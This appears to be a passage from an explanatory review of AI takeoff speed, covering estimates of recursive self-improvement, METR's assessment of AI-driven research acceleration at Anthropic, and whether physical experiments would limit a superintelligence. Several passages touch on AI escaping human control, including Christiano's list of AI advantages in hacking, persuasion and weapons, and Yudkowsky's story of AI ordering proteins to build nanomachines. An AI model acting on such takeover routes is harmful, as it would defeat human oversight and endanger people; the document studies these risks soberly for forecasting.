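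Ord thinks a plausible explosion would pass through several phases. Automation would first shorten the rounds, so growth would accelerate. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle at a high but steady exponential rate. Later it would level off as the systems approached a limit, such as the best that current algorithms or available data allow. Depending on where that limit lies, an explosion could end well above human ability or fairly close to it.

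He also warns that an estimate of r for the past few years cannot prove whether progress will run away or fizzle out. An r above 1 can fall later, and later gains can make up for an r below 1. Such estimates are still evidence, but they are weak when r is close to 1 and the measurements are rough, as is the case in 2026.

Ord does not conclude that takeoff would be safe or slow. Even if AI made research only ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, companies would make a decade of progress in a year.

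### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Most estimates of r concern what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They follow it around a loop with three links: research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result when the thing that drives it rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

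(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They set the return to research, which plays the role of r, at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Data on past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on this index. Each extra point on the index then has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

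Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that, but the economists made a rough estimate over a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

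Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think the effect of each point is increasing. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the recent effect if it has risen sharply. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused most of the company's recent acceleration.

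Another formula in the same paper indicates how much would have to change. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. Existing estimates put this measure between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold when AI researchers took about half the research budget, but at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. The estimates are out of date and combine two separate studies, but they suggest the loop could stay below the threshold for some time after AI became a major part of research.

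An acceleration might also be short or narrow. For example, if a training process has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the process can never become more than twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. Similarly, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

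Narrow progress could last longer, because the loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms. Algorithms could then improve quickly while other abilities, and the economy, changed slowly. The economists allow that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which would make the progress general.

In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe its numbers as "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

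The writer and futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 15% against 9%, imply that a less than twofold increase would be enough.

Different estimates of how much AI helps can explain much of a gap that size. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, rather than four times. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is only about 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be roughly three to seven times stronger. This is not Naam's calculation, but changing one survey figure can produce an answer close to his. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so neither survey is a firm basis for a forecast.

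Naam expects that AI will eventually improve itself without human help and that it will far surpass people in fields where computers can check every answer. But he does not expect either to cause a runaway explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. He thinks even full automation is some way off. His main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, in which the models were reliable without help only on very short ones.

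### Harder ideas and the example of mathematics

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas use research spending to reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement to the evidence and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

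Each doubling of software quality takes more effort than the last even at r = 2, so rising effort alone cannot show whether automated AI research would speed itself up. Garicano and Imas's finding makes a high r less likely, but it does not by itself show that r is below 1.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks such models underestimate how suddenly AI can become good at a subject. Like Christiano, he points to mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an AI system had produced a claimed solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in a few days. Patel says that in every field where computers can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best people within a few years.

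Patel argues that AI research is a field of this kind. Much of its progress comes from persistently trying many plausible ideas and combining methods from neighbouring subjects, which is how AI has succeeded in mathematics. Today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people and need no breaks, so he calculates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. Automated engineers could also build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as companies have now.

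Patel's example is a good reason not to assume that AI's contribution to research will keep growing as smoothly as it has. If AI suddenly became able to do most research tasks, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% a point, which is based on the past, would be a poor guide. The example is much less informative about r, which depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder once AI is doing the work. We would expect a burst of discoveries if AI were collecting all the results within its reach that people had not had time to look for. Cunningham and a colleague have compared this to picking apples up to a certain height, after which the picker has to grow taller to get more.

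Hardware could also limit the gains from the fiftyfold increase in work, a constraint that matters much less in mathematics. If tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, Patel's comparison holds up fairly well. If they don't, and σ is 0.5 as in the first column of the earlier table, 50 times as much labour on the same hardware would less than double the effective research effort.

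## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Every forecast of an intelligence explosion needs a starting value for how much AI helps AI researchers today. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence except what companies reported about their own staff and code. Anthropic then let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report concerns the path to general AI, since people at Anthropic still direct the research and AI mostly assists them.

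Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it could see, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

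In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so people who saw all of it might still disagree.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and worsen the risks. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important conclusions.

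### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of successive Anthropic models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This ratio depends on the old slope as much as the new one. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by 19 points a year since, for a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress and the true rate before October was 13.5 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4.

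METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, in part because the growth rate between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. Bot Mutiny reports that the result fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Other choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

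METR also made an overall judgement that included the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. At those two rates, a year would bring as much progress as about 16 months or three years did at the old rate.

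The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and where progress may have sped up less. Fixing a bug until the tests pass is well specified, but choosing which research project to spend a year on is not. Developers can also train models directly on tasks that a program can score, so an index of such tasks may rise faster than a model's general usefulness. However, METR found that AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

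### What could have made the line steeper

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but steady growth would not make the line steeper. If computing power triples every year, it should contribute about as much to progress in one year as in the next, and the old slope already includes that contribution. Computing power could explain the steeper line only if its growth had sped up. METR saw the company's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration.

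Some outsiders had suspected that it did. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that this might simply be because the model was larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR's conclusion is evidence against that explanation for the year as a whole, but the public can't check the figures behind it.

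Other causes are harder to exclude. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

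The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The speedup would be about 1.2 times if the overall pace has risen only to 1.3, and about 2.1 times if it has risen to 3. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

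METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic has tried to measure this shift by having its own models rate how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. They put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The speed of research may not have risen as much, because Claude may be leading the easier projects, or those where people still have to wait for experiments.

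### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

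METR treated the October figure as very weak evidence. It came from informal Slack polls, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff put little effort into their answers. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and framing of an earlier staff survey, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

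Even if AI does make individuals 12 times as fast, the company as a whole would speed up by less. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs and experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of its former time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether half is the right share.

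It is also unclear what the employees meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict interpretation of the earlier fourfold figure. Under it, Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

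Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that code was still as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

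A controlled experiment would avoid these problems, but METR has struggled to run one. In August 2025 it began its second study of how AI changes the time developers need for a task, with 10 developers from its first study and 47 new ones. For the new developers, METR (2026) estimated a time saving of only 4%, with a margin of error that included no effect. The real gain could be much higher, however, because the study may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Developers who now rely on AI for everything, for example, have little reason to join an experiment that sometimes forbids it.

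### Signs of a steadier pace

Public measures give much less support for a recent doubling. The best score by any company's model on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the best models had started improving twice as fast in October 2025, the score would have been nearly 180 by then.

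An earlier acceleration was visible to the public. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability, then tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering. The first of these appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes some of the progress they brought. If METR is right, Anthropic has sped up again since then.

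METR's time horizon, its measure of task length, has also been growing faster. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from a 2026 update that the rate is now about tenfold a year. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning several times without greatly increasing its total costs only while that share is small.

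These measurements are too rough to show whether the pace doubled again after October 2025. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice as long as the previous leader had managed two months before. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from slightly worse than the previous leader to 11 times better. The model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks, so too few remained to show the limit of its ability.

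OpenAI's record of its own research tasks also looks steadier. Naam read the results as roughly flat and used them to argue that the feedback loop is still weak. Because the tasks arise in real work, they are a better guide than ordinary benchmarks to how useful AI is in research. But they come from a different company, and a record of which tasks AI can finish does not measure how fast OpenAI's next model improves.

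Anthropic was more cautious than METR. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Zvi, it then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The technical report for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. All three figures fall within METR's confidence interval, so they could be estimates of the same acceleration, each based on a little more data than the last.

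### Models the public has not used

METR's data included three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Zvi argues that without them, someone could read the scores as a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper trend. Three models from one company over about four months are useful evidence of a lasting change, but they are few data points for fitting a trend.

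The delay before release affects public measures in a similar way. Suppose a company's best internal score rises by 1 point a month until October 2025 and by 2 points a month afterwards. If the company always releases its models a month after finishing them, the best public score rises by 23 points over the following year, so outsiders see nearly the whole acceleration. But if the delay grows from one month to five during that year, the best public score rises by only 15 points. Outsiders would think the pace of progress had risen by a quarter when it had doubled.

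Release delays can therefore hide an acceleration only temporarily, unless the delay keeps growing. If Anthropic releases models as good as Model 4 and the pace has doubled, public scores should rise unusually fast as they catch up.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic sped up while the industry did not. If a company starts behind its rivals and overtakes them, its scores rise faster than the best score across all companies. Revenue figures have the same problem. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in early 2026, compared with about ten times a year over the longer term. Some of that growth came from taking customers from competitors, so it isn't evidence that AI as a whole was advancing faster.

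### Anthropic's warning line

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic has set a warning threshold at about the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' abilities. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) says in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely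 to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, since the uncertainty is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

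The answer may also depend on what Anthropic counts. If it counts only the acceleration caused by AI, a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI gives a factor of about 1.7, still below the threshold. If it counts the company's whole rate of progress, it has probably reached the threshold or come very close. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

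### What a doubled pace means for takeoff

Gradualists could reasonably count this result in their favor. Christiano expected AI to visibly speed up research before any explosion. A company that progresses about twice as fast, mostly because AI assists its staff, is close to what he described. His view would look weaker if AI had contributed almost nothing before suddenly taking over the whole job.

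Proponents of a hard takeoff made less definite predictions about this stage. Yudkowsky's argument mainly concerns what happens after AI has far surpassed people, so it allows for either a large or a very small speed-up before general AI. Chan and colleagues' version fits METR's figures more closely, because a software-driven explosion in their model starts with several months of fairly modest acceleration, much like what METR found.

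The result fits less well with the expectation that diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power would cancel out most of AI's help. METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising for these reasons. It saw no evidence that ideas for better algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, or data would be a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident that it found them all.

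Suppose Anthropic has spent a year progressing at twice its old pace. The table compares three ways the next year could go, with progress measured in years at the old pace.

| What happens next | Pace in the second year | Progress after 6 months | Progress after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help stops growing | 2 throughout | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| The pace doubles once a year | 4 throughout | 2 years | 3.7 years |
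| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 4 for six months, 8 for three, 16 for six weeks, then 32 | 2 years | 7.3 years |

All three cases are identical for the first year, so METR's result cannot distinguish between them, and the second and third stay identical for another six months. The first two would fit most gradualists' views, while the third is an intelligence explosion and could become a hard takeoff if it continued past general AI. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also suggests that a change would be hard to recognise in time, since an equally rough measurement might not distinguish a pace of 2 from a pace of 4.

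## How far real-world experiments limit the pace

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade quickly. In medicine and manufacturing, someone has to grow the cells, build the machine or treat the patients, and then wait for the results. This delay may matter little on the path to general AI, because AI can learn much from text and digital work. It matters more between general AI and superintelligence, and most of all for how soon a superintelligence could change the physical world.

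### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of this objection in "Thinkism", a 2008 essay on The Technium. He accepts that people will probably build a machine smarter than themselves, possibly well before 2045, but says "not much" would happen the next day. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly's main example is ageing. He thinks nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them takes time because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that computers will simulate cells much faster than real cells live, but researchers would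 still have to check the simulations against real cells.

He expects AI to speed up discovery and hopes the effect will be large. His argument against instant results counts against a takeoff that transforms medicine and industry within days, but a decade of medical progress in two years would be consistent with nearly everything he says.

His claim about missing data is also partly a guess, because nobody knows how many discoveries scientists could still make from published experiments. These possible discoveries are the data overhang that Yudkowsky described.

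### Learning more from each observation

Yudkowsky had made nearly the opposite case a few months earlier, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, humanity is somewhat more intelligent than it is now and receives a series of pictures from another universe, sent by making stars flicker. The pictures contain about four million bits each and arrive ten years apart. By the third, people have worked out much of the other universe's physics.

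The people in the story stand for an AI that thinks so fast that a decade of thought might fit between two frames of a video. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Starting with N equally likely hypotheses, a perfect reasoner therefore needs about

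log₂ N

bits to find the right one. A million hypotheses need only 20. Human scientists use far more data than this, so Yudkowsky thinks the limit leaves a superintelligence enormous room to improve.

But the bits have to be relevant. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. A video of an apple contains millions of bits, but they are unlikely to help identify which molecule stops a tumour.

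Even in physics, a webcam video of a falling apple couldn't show whether Newton's or Einstein's theory was right, because the two predict almost exactly the same fall. A comment under titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* adds that Newton's theory is much simpler to write down, which would be a reason to prefer it. Better evidence for Einstein's theory came from Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight during an eclipse. A brilliant reasoner could have thought of the theory earlier and known which observations would test it, but someone would still have had to make them.

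The story's ending also depends on other people's experiments. The humans read a few of the aliens' physics papers and then order proteins from alien laboratories, much like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2013 report. The process from first contact to working nanomachines takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. The story avoids Kelly's objection by assuming that the papers contain enough data and that the designs work almost at once.

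Current AI systems are also far less efficient than this in training. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts their sample efficiency during training at about a millionth of a person's, though it is much better within a single session. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests a direct test by training an AI only on material from before 1700 and measuring how quickly it works out general relativity.

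### Designing a vaccine and testing it

Covid vaccines offer a way to compare the two views. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design about two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December.

A superintelligence could have saved at most two days on that design. Much of the remaining time went to making the vaccine, checking its safety and running a trial with about 30,000 people. Half of them received a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for people to catch the virus in everyday life. The main analysis came after 196 participants had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. Officials could not have made those infections happen sooner without deliberately exposing volunteers, although Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy for most such delays.

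A better reasoner might still have needed less of this evidence. Antibodies appear within weeks of vaccination, and someone who understood immunity well enough could perhaps have used them to predict how much protection the vaccine gave. Regulators later accepted antibody measurements for updated Covid vaccines, but by then the large trials had provided evidence that antibodies were a good guide to protection.

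For slower diseases, the wait is much longer. Suppose exactly one of ten candidate drugs prevents dementia, and testing each takes six years. A company that tested them one by one in random order would need 33 years on average. A company that knew which drug to choose would need six, as would one that paid for ten trials and ran them all at once. Intelligence could therefore save 27 years on average, but it couldn't save the last six unless the company found an earlier sign that the drug works.

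### A model of the search

Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, turns this reasoning into a model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He doesn't dispute that a superintelligence could be dangerous, but he doubts that it could quickly invent the physical technologies that many takeoff scenarios require.

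In his model, an agent faces a pool of untested hypotheses, most of them useless. It repeats three steps:

1. It chooses a hypothesis. With probability β, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. β is the model's measure of intelligence.
2. It tests the hypothesis, which takes the same time whatever the agent's intelligence.
3. If the hypothesis proves useful, the agent adds it to its knowledge. This may let it test others that depend on the first.

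If a share r of the pool is useful, the chance of choosing a useful hypothesis is

π = β + (1 − β)r

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, their chances of finding a useful one are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one in twenty is useful, the chances are 0.145 and 0.905, and it is about 6.2 times as fast. As r, the share of useful hypotheses, approaches zero, the advantage rises toward its limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

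Luuk then ran 100 simulations of each of six situations. In the table, one unit is the time a quick digital test takes, and a physical test takes 100 units. Some situations require approvals, which make certain crucial tests take 5 or 20 times as long.

| Situation | Time for the ordinary agent | Time for the superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
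| The same, with three useless hypotheses added for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research from little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research from little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical research with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The first two rows show what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. When the remaining problems are easy, even an ordinary agent soon finds the answers, so a superintelligent agent is less than twice as fast. Adding useless hypotheses raises this advantage to 7.5 times, but mostly because the ordinary agent wastes so much time on them. The superintelligent agent also becomes slightly slower than before.

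In physical research, many hypotheses are useless and each test is also slow. The superintelligent agent needs the equivalent of about ten physical tests, and the ordinary agent needs about 88. If each test took three months, the superintelligent agent would finish in roughly two and a half years and the ordinary agent in 22. Finishing in two and a half years would be extraordinary progress, but Luuk counts a takeoff as fast only if it lasts between minutes and a couple of weeks.

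Approvals slow the superintelligent agent more than the ordinary one because it otherwise wastes so little time. In digital research, they make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long, compared with 1.6 times for the ordinary agent.

### What the model leaves out

The limit of nine comes directly from the two values of β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that picked almost entirely at random, the advantage in physical research rose to 82 times. The model is therefore no guide to how many times faster than people a superintelligence would be. Its more robust result is a minimum time. If reaching a goal takes n tests in sequence and each takes a time τ, even a perfect chooser needs

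n × τ

A superintelligence could overcome this limit by reducing either number. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to sequence most of one human genome, and a modern machine can sequence a whole genome in about a day. Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest assumption. He notes that a new instrument also needs testing, but acknowledges that it could make all later tests much faster, which the model doesn't account for.

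Each test in the model also answers only one yes-or-no question, so the model leaves out much of what Yudkowsky has in mind. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, far too many to test one at a time. But if one of them were the right one, the answers to about 110 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could identify it. With one experiment a month, that would take about nine years if each experiment answered one question, and 11 months if each answered ten. Real experiments are rarely so informative, but scientists often learn about many hypotheses from one result.

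Luuk argues that richer experiments would change little because his best agents already waste few tests. This seems right only within the model, where every useful fact needs its own test. An experiment that established ten facts at once would lower the minimum number of tests needed.

The agents also run their tests one after another. Running many at once would help when the tests don't depend on each other's results. Luuk replies that this produces more results but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner, and that later discoveries often build on earlier ones. Both points apply to the dementia drugs, where ten simultaneous trials still take six years. But parallel testing could also remove nearly all the wasted time for ordinary researchers, which would reduce the advantage of superintelligence.

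Finally, the model doesn't include discoveries made by reasoning alone. Luuk notes that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. But they used the theory throughout those 48 years. A superintelligence could likewise build on a conclusion it had good reason to believe but hadn't confirmed, though it would risk some mistakes.

### Learning on the job

Christiano expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control, as Patel (2026) summarises in the November interview *Paul Christiano*.

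Such a system could start work in the real world without knowing everything about it, provided it then learned quickly, as Clune proposed for agents trained in simulation. Christiano therefore claims less than Yudkowsky does. A system that needed twenty real attempts at a task, rather than three frames of video, could still learn it far faster than people do.

Many copies of an AI could gain real-world experience at once and pool it, as they can in simulation. This would help most with work that gives quick feedback, such as sales calls or customer service. But a company would have to put its AI into ordinary workplaces, where other people could see what it can do. That would make the takeoff more gradual than one confined to a data centre.

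Current systems have trouble even with some short tasks. The Dwarkesh essay on learning at work argues that AI improves fastest on tasks it can repeat thousands of times under identical conditions. Developers can make a thousand copies of a programming task, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. The essay gives this as one reason AI has improved more slowly at using websites than at programming, although a computer can check both kinds of task.

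The amount of real-world experience a dangerous system would need also depends on its goal. Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describe possible AI advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. An AI could practise hacking almost entirely on computers. Practising persuasion requires people, but a conversation takes minutes. New weapons are closest to Kelly's examples because their designers would probably have to build and test them.

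### When a simulation can replace an experiment

Simulation might replace some of these physical tests. Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that reality, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, so developers could simulate the physical world and train an AI on the results. The newsletter's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* replies that this works only for physical tasks that are simple enough.

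Knowing the rules of physics isn't enough to calculate what will happen. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, and they usually need experiments to find where those approximations fail.

Simulation has largely replaced explosive testing of nuclear weapons in the United States, which last carried out such a test in 1992. Its weapons laboratories now use supercomputer simulations, together with smaller experiments that don't produce a nuclear explosion, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They can do this partly because they have records from more than a thousand earlier tests, and because the warheads are close to designs already tested.

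One of the same laboratories had much less success in predicting controlled fusion, another of Kelly's examples. The National Ignition Facility in California fires powerful lasers at a target holding a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. Simulations suggested that its scientists could reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by 2012. The real capsules performed much worse, and the scientists needed another ten years of experiments and design changes to reach ignition, in December 2022.

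The difference seems to be how far each simulation had to go beyond existing data. The weapons laboratories mostly studied small changes to familiar devices, while the fusion scientists tried to reach conditions that nobody had produced in a laboratory. Robots show a similar pattern. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* reports that the company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, but that hammering a nail is harder to learn this way.

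Simulation can therefore replace many experiments in a field where researchers have already done a lot of them. It helps less with inventions unlike anything in the data, and a takeoff that transformed industry quickly would depend on many of those. A superintelligence might write better simulators and would probably know better which predictions to trust. But scientists at the National Ignition Facility discovered what their simulations had missed largely by firing the lasers.

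### Software, factories and medicine

Kelly's objection is much weaker against a takeoff in software. Patel's examples of quick measures of success in AI research include how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. None requires a laboratory, although the tests use computing power, which may be scarce.

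Patel also helped fund a comparison of the training data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. In that comparison, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers had become better at filtering text and generating new examples, work that automated researchers could also do entirely within a data centre.

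Cindy Wu objects that choosing a measure that an AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI. This is a serious problem because a system might get better at video games without getting better at science. Patel replies that general improvements show up on many different measures at once. That makes a narrow gain harder to mistake for a general one, but the measures he lists can all be taken quickly, so they wouldn't test whether a system was good at running a ten-year project.

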